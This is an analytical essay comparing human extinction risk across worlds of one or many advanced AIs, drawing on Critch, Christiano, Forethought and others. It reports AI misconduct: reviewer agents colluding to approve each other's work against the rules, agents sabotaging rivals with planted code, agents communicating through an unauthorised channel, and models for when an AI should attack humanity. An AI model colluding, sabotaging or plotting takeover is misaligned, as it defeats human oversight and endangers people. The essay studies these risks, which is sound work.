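Once AIs fall into a shared habit, it can last. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of AIs that checked each other's work. The rules let them approve it only after seeing a complete record, but the record was always too large to send through the channel between them, so the honest verdict was always to reject. A reward favoured approval, and pairs drifted into approving each other's work anyway. After Cahyono told them that the reward had stopped, both agents still approved in 56, 97 or 100 percent of rounds, depending on which of three models the pair ran. Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit. When Cahyono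 replaced one agent with a fresh copy of a different model and left the reward in place, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

AIs can get stuck in conflict just as easily. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several agents access to one computer system. Each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and started fighting. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rivals' processes and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. In some runs, the agents realized that their rivals just had conflicting orders, told them so and stopped escalating.

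Much of the contrast comes from the payoffs. Cahyono's pairs could both earn a reward by approving each other's work, whereas only one of Anthropic's agents could get its way. Misaligned AIs may face the first situation while taking power from people, and something closer to the second when they divide up the world afterwards. They would then cooperate in the takeover, which hurts people, and fail to cooperate afterwards, when cooperation would help people. Unintended cooperation has already occurred at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board (Shivam, 2026). About 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

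All of these agents were working on tasks that people had set, in systems that people could switch off. The turf war most closely resembles an industrial race, and even there some agents negotiated a truce. We can't assume either that misaligned AIs will act as one or that they will always fight.

### Whether the AIs' laws would protect people

A more hopeful argument is that AIs might spare humans out of self-interest. AIs that expect to live alongside one another for a long time would want secure property and predictable rules, since any of them might otherwise be robbed. Human work may be worth very little by then, but if those rules also covered humans, people could live off investments and pensions, as retired people do now. Societies do not usually confiscate the wealth of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people would fear being next. AIs also become obsolete as newer models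 replace them, so they too might want rules that protect the old and less capable. And if people pose no threat, AIs would gain very little by killing them.

Skeptics point out that people would have almost nothing to bargain with. An AI might value the materials in a city more than anything the people living there could do for it. Rival conquerors have often respected one another's property while taking land from weaker peoples, and AIs could treat humans the same way. The comparison with retired people is also flawed, because a young person will almost certainly be old one day but an AI will never be human.

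Law may well protect people from robbery and murder by AIs, but it protects them from extinction as a side effect of industry only if the AIs can already make binding agreements. A law against theft doesn't keep the air breathable, even for people who own a lot. If people kept even a ten-thousandth of the world's resources, they could in principle pay 100,000 times over for a delay that cost the AIs a billionth of the total. But the payment would make people safe only if every AI with heavy industry accepted the delay and the others could punish any that cheated. AIs able to enforce such a delay on one another could have stopped the race anyway.

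### Fighting before anyone has won

Misaligned AIs might fight each other, or attack people before any of them is strong enough to win. An AI that waits grows stronger, but it also gives developers time to release more AIs with goals incompatible with its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 percent and doubles every year, while the number of equally strong AIs, including itself, starts at one and grows by half every year. If it must defeat humanity and then win a contest in which each AI has an equal chance, it does best to wait between six and seven years. By then it is sure to defeat humanity, but it is one of about fifteen AIs, so its overall chance is roughly 7 percent. If the number of AIs triples every year instead, its overall chance falls from the start, so it does best to attack immediately, despite a 99 percent chance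 of failure.

People would probably notice a series of failed attacks. They might shut down the AIs responsible and become much more careful about building new ones. Any AI that came close to victory would also threaten all the others, which might then help people stop it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humans to small states, which can gain influence by joining coalitions. Human help could be decisive while people still run the power stations, chip factories and armies, but once machines run all of those, an AI would have little reason to seek human support. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that a long and inconclusive war could make humanity a civilian casualty.

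So early fighting mostly lowers the chance that misaligned AIs come to rule. It has less bearing on the risk once several of them do. The fighting itself could also kill a great many people. An AI ally need not care about human welfare in general. It might stop a rival from releasing a plague because the plague would help the rival, while its own factories keep polluting as much as before.

### The claim that several AIs are always better

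In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) concludes that people are better off with several AIs than with one in every final scenario. In the best scenario, all the AIs want to help, but Wu argues that several are still safer than one because they can correct an AI that misreads its task and, for instance, drugs everyone to make them happy. In the intermediate scenario, people join forces with friendly AIs against hostile ones. Only the worst scenario concerns AIs that don't care about people at all. Wu expects the AIs in that scenario to enslave humans and later discard them whether one AI rules or many, but thinks complete extermination is far less likely with many.

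Wu gives two sensible reasons to think that a deliberate extermination of humanity might fail, even though it takes only one determined AI to attempt it. An AI might block a rival's attempt if it thought the rival would gain more from the result. People might also recover unnoticed while the AIs are busy fighting each other.

Industrial by-products, by contrast, could make the air unbreathable without any AI trying to do so, and the pollution from several industries adds up. Blocking a rival's weapons would not reduce its waste heat. An AI could attack its rival's factories to slow it down, but it would do so to give its own an advantage, and the fighting might make both expand faster.

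Wu also defines competition as a situation that stays stable for a significant time, with no AI able to destroy or control another. This excludes some of the most dangerous cases, including those in which each AI believes that a slightly larger industry would let it win outright. In the best scenario, correcting errors depends on rules that all the AIs and humans agree on in advance, and it is unclear whether misaligned AIs could agree on such rules. Wu concedes that people might end up miserable in a world of many AIs, but argues that having a choice is better than having none, even if people choose wrongly. That may be a good reason to want some say in the outcome, but it doesn't make survival more likely.

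## One dominant AI that serves its human owners

A dominant AI that is aligned with a human owner does what the owner wants, and the owner needs breathable air and drinkable water. Human survival therefore no longer depends on whether training left the AI with a faint preference for keeping people alive. The value *v* that decides whether people survive now includes the owner's own life, while the loss *c* from sparing them stays small because the AI still has no rivals.

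Hardly anyone would choose to suffocate to avoid a month's delay, even though a delay matters more to people than to an AI that intends to settle galaxies. People make shorter plans, and for an owner who expects to live another forty years, a month is 1/480 of the time left. A sole owner who learns that industry is close to ruining the air can also halt all of it with one order, without anyone else's agreement.

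Judged only by the risk of extinction, these advantages make a world with one obedient, dominant AI look like the safest of the five. But they protect the owner better than everyone else. An owner could live in a comfortable shelter while factories made the surface unlivable, and would lose no income when the workers died, because machines would do the work. Humanity would then survive only if the shelter held enough people to sustain a population. Everyone else would depend on the owner being reluctant to kill billions of people, as most people would be.

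*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody corrects it, even when the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend.

### One person, one government or all of humanity

The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects a future worth having if a dominant AI serves either a reasonably selfless person or humanity's collective interest. An owner might be selfish and use the AI against that collective interest, so the risk of extinction depends partly on who can overrule the owner.

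A single person would face the fewest checks. As the research group Forethought points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), even dictators today rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Loyal AIs could replace all of them, including the allies who helped the ruler take power. Nobody could then refuse an order to run the factories harder. A ruler could also leave AIs to pursue the same goals indefinitely after the ruler's death, when keeping the air breathable would no longer matter for the ruler's own survival.

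A government contains many people who want to stay alive, and it usually has rules for replacing its leader. Those rules might not last once the government controls a superintelligence. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI overrides every existing authority. An engineer could prepare such a coup by hiding a backdoor in the AI.

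Forethought describes slower ways that an AI working for a government could end up working for one person. An army in a hurry might buy robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Or the head of an AI company might tell its AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and each generation might pass that loyalty on until the army depends on AIs that have it. A successful coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually give the coup's leader control of the rest of the world.

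An AI that served all of humanity would take into account everyone's wish to stay alive, so it would have the strongest reason to limit industry. But it would have to work out what humanity wants, and if it got this wrong, perhaps nobody would have the authority to tell it so. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first such AIs will follow orders instead, because the people in charge like power, prefer their own values to everyone else's, and will probably find obedience easier to engineer. The owner of an AI that follows orders can at least correct it along the way.

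### How people could still die out

The owner of a dominant AI might not mind if humanity ended, and it would take only one such person to cause extinction. An owner who wants people to live could still make a mistake that nobody can undo. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, considers this "a very big deal", because an AI capable of seizing the world would probably avoid disastrous errors, while a human ruler might not. Davidson grants that a ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too. A fatal mistake would therefore probably require an owner who ignores the AI's warnings, or has told it to stop giving them, and has no colleagues who can make the owner listen.

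A single owner also tends to apply one policy to the whole planet. If a hundred countries choose their own industrial methods, a lethal one may poison a single region first and serve as a warning to the others. But a hundred countries also make more decisions that could go wrong for everyone. Fast growth leaves little time to learn in either case. If industry doubles every two months, an owner who checks its effects once a year will find it 64 times as large each time. With monthly checks, it grows by 41 percent between checks. Because a single owner has no rivals, it can check often and slow down when something looks wrong.

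Rendall and colleagues compare badly specified goals to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. They warn that an AI might understand what its designers want and still pursue the objective they gave it. Such an AI is not aligned in the narrow sense, but an aligned AI could also carry out a lethal instruction if its owner wanted the result and ignored the consequences, or died before learning of them. An order to produce as much energy as possible is far more dangerous as a permanent goal than as an instruction for the coming year.

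Even an obedient AI will probably help to design its replacement. Millidge stresses that people get only one attempt at aligning a dominant AI, and that its alignment has to survive repeated self-improvement. If each new generation has a 99 percent chance of staying aligned, the chance that alignment lasts is about 90 percent over ten generations and 37 percent over a hundred. In a world of many AIs, people could learn from a faulty one and improve the next. Millidge thinks this matters a great deal, because people have almost never solved a hard problem on the first try without feedback.

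Millidge also describes how competition can weaken alignment. AIs that devote some of their effort to helping people will grow more slowly than AIs that devote everything to growth, so over time the helpful ones become less helpful or are outgrown. A dominant AI doesn't face this pressure, and its owner can refuse to build the next generation, but might not. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success with alignment would make people complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

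The AI might also have been misaligned from the start. Forethought notes that a coup could appear to succeed until the AIs that carried it out took power for themselves. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a successful coup would be evidence that the AIs were aligned, since they could have kept the country but handed it to the person who gave the order. Another replied that anyone attempting a coup has to trust the AIs and cannot easily use humans to control them, so the attempt makes it easier for misaligned AIs to take over. Handing over the country would also be weak evidence of alignment, because a misaligned AI might do the same if it expected a better opportunity later.

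### The road to dominance

Other states may see a monopoly coming and try to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear its rivals' nuclear weapons, perhaps because it could shoot down every missile, and could do what it liked to those rivals. Leaders who expect a rival to reach that position may attack before it does.

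Both sides would do better to share the gains peacefully, but as Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the future winner cannot bind itself to honour the deal. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use a dominant AI to destroy them. A ruthless government could keep its promises until it was strong enough to break them, so the penalty for breaking them would have to exceed everything it could gain from conquest. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and great power may change those who hold it.

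Patell and Guest think uncertain rivals are easier to reassure. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it against them. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival values its independence at 1, subjugation at 0 and a preventive war at 0.4. It attacks if it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 60 percent. If it gives each of the three conditions a 90 percent chance, it puts the chance of subjugation at 73 percent and attacks. If American restraint lowers the chance of the third condition to 60 percent, the chance of subjugation falls to 49 percent, and the rival holds back even though it still thinks subjugation is about as likely as not. The restraint also only has to last until the rival catches up.

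Nuclear weapons make a preventive war less attractive. If the rival valued the war at 0.1, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure of subjugation before attacking. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might not eliminate the target's programme. Still, they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AIs were improving explosively. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily during an AI race.

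Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of a preventive war over advanced AI is low in absolute terms. But the danger remains if leaders believe AI will give a decisive advantage, even if they are wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, therefore treat the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage as a security risk in its own right. They propose making the AI industry more resilient, based on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

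A race also makes the winner's AI less likely to be aligned. If the first state or company to build superintelligence wins everything, spending time on safety could mean losing the race. Suppose, again for illustration, that hurrying leaves a 30 percent chance that the winning AI is misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned winner kills everyone 25 percent of the time, as in Greenblatt's estimate, and an aligned one does so 1 percent of the time. The total risk of extinction, leaving out war, is then 8.2 percent, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from misaligned AI. Slowing the race might therefore lower the total a lot, while making the aligned outcome even safer would barely change it.

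### Stopping anyone else from building one

The strongest reason to accept these dangers is that the alternative may be worse. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if nobody intervenes, more and more people will own obedient AIs capable of improving themselves, and eventually one owner will tell an AI to hide, build up its abilities in secret factories and attack before anyone else does. The first group or groups to control such an AI may therefore try to stop others from building more, even at considerable risk.

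The essay suggests that a handful of AIs under a few governments might be survivable, "but not indefinitely". If, for example, each owner has an independent 1 percent chance per year of ordering an all-out attack, then with five owners the chance of an attack is about 5 percent each year and 92 percent over fifty years. With a hundred owners, it is 63 percent in the first year. For comparison, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Real owners would deter one another and learn from near misses, so the yearly risk might not stay constant, but it is hard to see how it would stay low as the number of owners grew.

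Stopping others would be dangerous too. If AI progress is fairly slow, the leading AI will have to rely on ordinary methods, such as hacking rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The essay expresses the hope that a few governments with similar values will act together, declare a moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. A coalition strong enough to do this would make the world unipolar.

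A campaign like this would look to rivals much like the conquest they feared. Amadori and colleagues describe how a state could make its dominance permanent by using a decisive advantage to shut down all other AI programmes, through threats or fighting. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the most dangerous period may come after one side has taken the lead, when it must decide whether to let others catch up.

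### What concentrated power threatens

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists seven dangers of putting one organisation in charge. Several concern how people would live rather than whether they would survive.

| Danger | What it mainly threatens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Value lock-in | Freedom and justice | People could live indefinitely under values that most of them reject. |
| Institutional stagnation | Freedom and progress | A large institution drifts from its purpose and stifles new ideas. |
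| Internal corruption | Both freedom and survival | Ruthless people tend to win the struggle at the top, and they may care least about other lives. |
| Single points of failure | Survival | One accident, theft or act of blackmail could affect everything. |
| Deception by AI | Survival | One organisation may fail to notice that its AI has other goals. |
| First strikes | Survival | Rivals may attack before the monopoly is complete. |
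| Totalitarian precedents | Freedom and justice | Past regimes with unchecked power have committed severe abuses and even genocide, but did not aim to kill all humans. |

On deception, the essay argues that one organisation usually spends less on red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find faults) than a whole ecosystem does, which is a good reason to want outside testers. But an organisation without competitors would have more time to test, if it chose to use it. Single points of failure are harder to avoid, because it is useful to have one place from which people can stop all harmful industry, but a thief or a software fault could cause harm through the same place. The essay concludes that many AIs may be the lesser evil. Someone could agree because one dominant AI would threaten freedom, and still think that it carries less risk of extinction.

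Other writers on concentrated power also focus on freedom. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the extreme risk as "enduring and severe global disempowerment of the majority of people". The forum essay *Extreme power concentration* warns that even if AI reliably does what its operators want, it could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any in history.

Davidson leans towards thinking that human rule would be worse than AI rule. Davidson argues that today's AIs are kinder and more honest than most people because developers reward those traits, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. An AI that seized power would have failed to learn deference to people, but its other values might still be decent. A person who seized power would be more likely than most to be narcissistic and callous, and might be sadistic or vengeful. But Davidson also notes that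 a secure ruler has less to gain from mistreating people, and that future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human rule was probably better on average.

Davidson compares how good the future would be, and cruelty matters enormously to that. It matters less for extinction, because even a cruel ruler needs breathable air and people to rule. The drives Davidson fears automated training might produce, such as an aversion to doing anything a task doesn't strictly require, are closer to the indifference that could let industry kill everyone. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction can therefore accept most of the case against human rulers and still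 prefer a human ruler to a misaligned AI.

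## Many AIs serving rival humans: extinction through industrial competition

The people who run rival firms and states, each with its own obedient AI, all need breathable air, just as a sole owner would. But none of them can order the others' factories to stop. An owner who slows production alone falls behind the rest and may suffocate anyway, so humanity could die out even if every AI obeys its owner and no owner wants anybody dead.

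In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES research agenda, describes in detail how this might happen. He tells several versions of a story in which companies automate themselves until nothing they do depends on people.

### The Production Web

The story begins when competing technology companies build management software with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. The software analyzes a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives, and firms that leave most decisions to humans fall behind.

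The most automated firms negotiate faster and close more deals, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls the production web, a group of companies that needs nothing from any company outside it. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers retire with generous packages.

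For a while people do very well. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove in court that the firms are doing harm. Because banks run by humans are too slow, the firms start paying one another in digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too closely tied to basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The firms no longer have to please people, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which machines can do without, until humans can't survive.

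Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand regular reports on how the firms' spending benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that involves many agents and tends to reach the same result whichever of them carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front can swap places with those at the back without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, since a firm that insists on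 human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough to stop the process, and might be harder than changing the rules for all the companies.

Critch grants that a single AI could also cover the Earth with factories, but he thinks rivals are more likely to, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. In his quickest version of this scenario, three automated organisations build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The organisations agree to divide the Earth between them to avoid fighting. People die anyway because, although the AIs can bargain perfectly well, none of them bargains to protect the air.

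### Whether the firms' AIs are aligned

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story is not about aligned AIs. She argued that the software fails its owners, which is the ordinary alignment problem and could happen with only one AI. Christiano agreed. He asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI served the shareholders. An aligned AI chief executive, he said, would tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as it had into building factories.

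The story partly supports the objectors. Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, shaped by training that rewarded productive business practices. In the discussion, he said he would have called such firms "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to call them misaligned.

Critch also defended the story by treating alignment as a matter of degree. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board often, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Each concession reduces alignment only slightly, but the losses accumulate,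 just as multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero.

Christiano disagreed, replying that an AI is "a paradigm example of being misaligned" if it keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. He considered an AI misaligned, too, if it behaves well only when people can check and knows that its actions will kill them.

Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that does what its principal wants, Christiano is right that an AI that foresees disaster and keeps quiet is misaligned. But if the AI tells the board that the race may kill everyone, and the board orders it to keep going because the other firms won't stop, the AI is aligned and people can still die. Critch's boards hear only that alignment will get a little worse, which is much easier to ignore. For his story to work with fully aligned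 AIs, the boards would have to fail to reach a bargain even though they knew that failure could kill everyone.

Whether the principal is a person also matters. One commenter observed that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the people who own its shares. An AI that faithfully serves the share price may then be working against every human who profits from it. The sole owner of a dominant AI needs air, but companies and government departments don't. If an AI serves an institution, concern for human survival has to come from the people who run the institution or the laws that bind it.

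Another participant traced the disagreement to the difficulty of the board's checks. If a small team could realign the AI in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why firms skipped the checks. If each check took a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned from the start. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking will be a bottleneck because a shrinking group of people has to vouch for a growing amount of machine work. Using AIs to check other AIs creates false confidence because they share blind spots. The paper predicts a drift towards a "Hollow Economy" with high measured output and little human control, unless societies build shared means of verification and make firms pay for failures. In such an economy, boards might skip important checks and see nothing wrong in the accounts.

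### What a firm gives up by looking after people

Christiano's other objection was that competition is too weak to force this result. He drew on Shulman's argument about two civilisations spreading through space. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives and the other only wants to spread. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it waits to create happy lives until it has reached the most distant galaxies. Until then, its probes only have to carry extra instructions, which Shulman guessed might slow them by a trillionth.

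The same reasoning applies to an economy. Christiano estimated that if most people save 99 percent of their income and one person saves 95 percent, that person will have lost about half of their share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the loss is nearer to a third, which strengthens Christiano's argument.) An owner could therefore spend a lot on human needs and remain a major power for a very long time.

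Critch accepted that supporting humans requires very little sacrifice in the long run, but not that this holds early in a race between many powers. He has a point, because people need breathable air throughout the race. Owners can still protect people in shelters with a delay of only a few hours, but keeping the whole surface livable may require slower growth. If industry doubles every two months and ten equal owners are racing, an owner that pauses for a month while the others continue loses about 27 percent of its share. Christiano's argument therefore gives more reason to expect some survivors than to expect a habitable Earth.

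When asked where the competitive advantage comes from, Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A business subculture that cares only about power develops within one of them. Its firms are slightly more productive, but not enough to alarm regulators. The other culture copies these firms to keep up, and eventually the subculture runs both. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would gain more of it than people who invest just as much but want it for something else. He also doubted that rival industries would cooperate across borders better than their governments. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch replied that two highly automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That is possible, but owners who care about people could make the same deal.

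Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought governments would intervene. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. He argued that these few powers could force everyone else to slow down. They had invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction, and they had avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AIs were honest, their leaders would learn that everyone, themselves included, was about to die. Shulman concluded that reasonably good alignment between each AI and its owner would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He acknowledged that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

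Critch put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent at most.

### A commons game with ten blocs

A hypothetical game shows how well-informed owners could still end up in a ruinous race. Ten blocs, each with its own loyal AI, choose between holding back and expanding at full speed. Expanding gains a bloc 3 units and adds 2 percentage points to the risk that industry ruins the planet. Each bloc values its survival at 100 units, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by 2 units. A bloc therefore gains 1 unit on balance by expanding, whatever the others do. But if all ten expand, the risk is 20 percent and each bloc is 17 units worse off than if all had held back.

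| What the blocs do | Result for a bloc that expands | Result for a bloc that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| All ten expand | −17 | – |
| Eight expand, two hold back | −13 | −16 |
| One expands, nine hold back | +1 | −2 |
| All ten hold back | – | 0 |

The owners in this game are careful and well advised. A loyal AI that explained the whole table to its owner would still report that expanding is the owner's best choice as long as the others' choices are fixed. But it would also report that a treaty binding all ten blocs is worth 17 units to the owner, which gives the AI a strong motive to seek one. Now suppose the blocs belong to AIs that are indifferent to human survival, and that the ruined planet suits machines well enough. Each AI gets 3 units in the race and nothing under the treaty, so it has no reason to sign. The main advantage of loyal AIs over indifferent ones in a competitive world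 is that their owners lose if the race continues.

The trap also depends on how much the owners value survival. A bloc that values it above 150 holds back even if nobody else does, because 2 points of risk then outweigh 3 units. A bloc that values it below 15 prefers the race to a treaty. Between those figures, every bloc wants an agreement but is tempted to break it. The temptation is only 1 unit, so a slightly larger penalty would deter all ten from cheating, provided that the others would notice. The blocs don't all have to sign at once. If two made a pact while the other eight kept racing, those two would each end at minus 16 instead of minus 17.

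Putting all ten industries under one owner would not always help. If the 3 units gained by expanding each industry are new wealth, a selfish owner who values their own survival at 100 gains 30 by expanding all ten and loses 20, so they expand. If the 3 units are mostly market share taken from the other nine, a sole owner has little to gain. Single ownership therefore removes the danger from competition for market share, but not the danger from an owner's desire for wealth.

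Kosoy argued that if each AI serves its owner well, the owners can ask their AIs to solve the bargaining problem. Even AIs that are bad at cooperating would have a motive to redesign themselves if they saw some chance that the others would do the same. Another commenter asked why automated chief executives that all foresaw the same disaster would not propose a deal to one another.

Critch expects AIs to bargain successfully over simple objectives such as production, but fail over complicated ones such as safeguarding human values. That fear is reasonable for much of what people care about. But the oxygen content of the air is about as easy to measure as steel output, so limits on heat and pollution may be among the easier agreements to write. Enforcing them is harder, especially if an owner might secretly build factories or refuse to sign.

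### Owners who accept being replaced

By 2024 Critch had become much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15 percent. He gave a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first AIs with general human-level abilities and die out as a result, and a 50 percent chance that humanity gets through that stage but then gradually hands the Earth over to machines and dies out. The gradual process therefore kills everyone in about 77 percent of the futures in which humanity survives the first stage (50 divided by 65). Critch thought this process would most likely begin in the 2030s, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

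Critch's 50 percent estimate includes deaths from armed conflict as well as from side effects such as pollution and resource depletion. He expects the economy to split in two. The "machine economy" consists of industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The "human economy" consists of industries that serve only people, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. Once the machine economy can run by itself, the human economy can decline without slowing it down.

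Critch expects this to happen because some people will let it. He calls their attitude "successionism": they foresee that machines will replace humanity within their lifetimes, and they accept it. He expects 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate the process and grow more powerful as it continues, until machines replace them too. Some are devoted to their own goals or their tribe's and don't much mind what happens to everyone else, and others focus only on a short-term aim. Some think humanity deserves to die out. Others regard AIs as humanity's children, love an AI, or think a future of superior minds is worth the loss of humanity.

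In the 2021 argument, the boards in the production web wanted to live, so Christiano could object that an honest AI would warn them and they would act. But a successionist could hear the same warning and carry on. Better alignment would not help anyone else, because the AI would already be perfectly aligned with its owner.

Critch has talked with hundreds of colleagues in AI, and based on these conversations he believes that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, are comfortable with human extinction for the sake of other goals. These conversations are a poor guide to the views of people in general, because AI developers may be unusually drawn to the idea. Saying that humanity doesn't deserve to survive is also very different from running a factory that poisons one's own children. But the owners of powerful AIs will not be a random sample of people. If those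 who don't mind the risk move faster, they may be more common among the winners of a race than in the general population.

Suppose 5 percent of possible owners are successionists. If one person drawn at random owns the only powerful AI, there is a 5 percent chance that the owner is a successionist. If ten people drawn independently each own a powerful AI, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them is (1 − 0.95^10). Whether ten owners are more dangerous than one then depends on how many successionists it takes to cause a disaster.

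| Successionists needed among ten owners | Chance of having that many |
|---|---|
| At least one | 40% |
| At least two | 8.6% |
| At least three | 1.2% |

By this measure, ten owners are more dangerous than one if one or two successionists are enough to cause extinction, and safer if it takes three. One is enough if a single owner's industry can ruin the air and the others can't stop it in time. One may also be enough if a treaty collapses as soon as anybody refuses to join. In the commons game, one bloc is not enough, since it adds only 2 points of risk by itself. The other nine could also compensate it for holding back. It would give up 3 units, and each of the nine would contribute a third of a unit to avoid a loss of 2. This would work on an owner who is merely selfish, but probably not on one who wants humanity gone.

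Critch proposes strengthening the industries that serve people, so that large businesses keep a commercial interest in human survival. He was founding a health-care company at the time, and wrote the essay partly to explain why. Businesses that serve people could lobby for clean air and farmland, but they would have less influence if their customers had little money left to spend.

### Losing power first

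People might also lose their influence without anyone choosing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If machines do all this work and AI companies pay the taxes, a state has much less reason to care what its citizens want.

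Any firm or government that keeps its human workers risks losing to one that replaces them with AI. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. So as people lose economic power, they also lose political power they might have used to regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. For example, if the economy grows a thousandfold while people's total income grows tenfold, they can buy far more of anything that factories make cheaply. But the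 amount of land is fixed. If its price rises in line with the economy, people's income buys only a hundredth as much land as before, and they could starve even if the air stayed clean.

The step from disempowerment to extinction is the least developed part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because people need substantial resources to flourish, but most of their paper explains how people lose influence. People who already own farmland could refuse to sell it, so everyone would die only if the last landowners lost their land or the state stopped enforcing their ownership.

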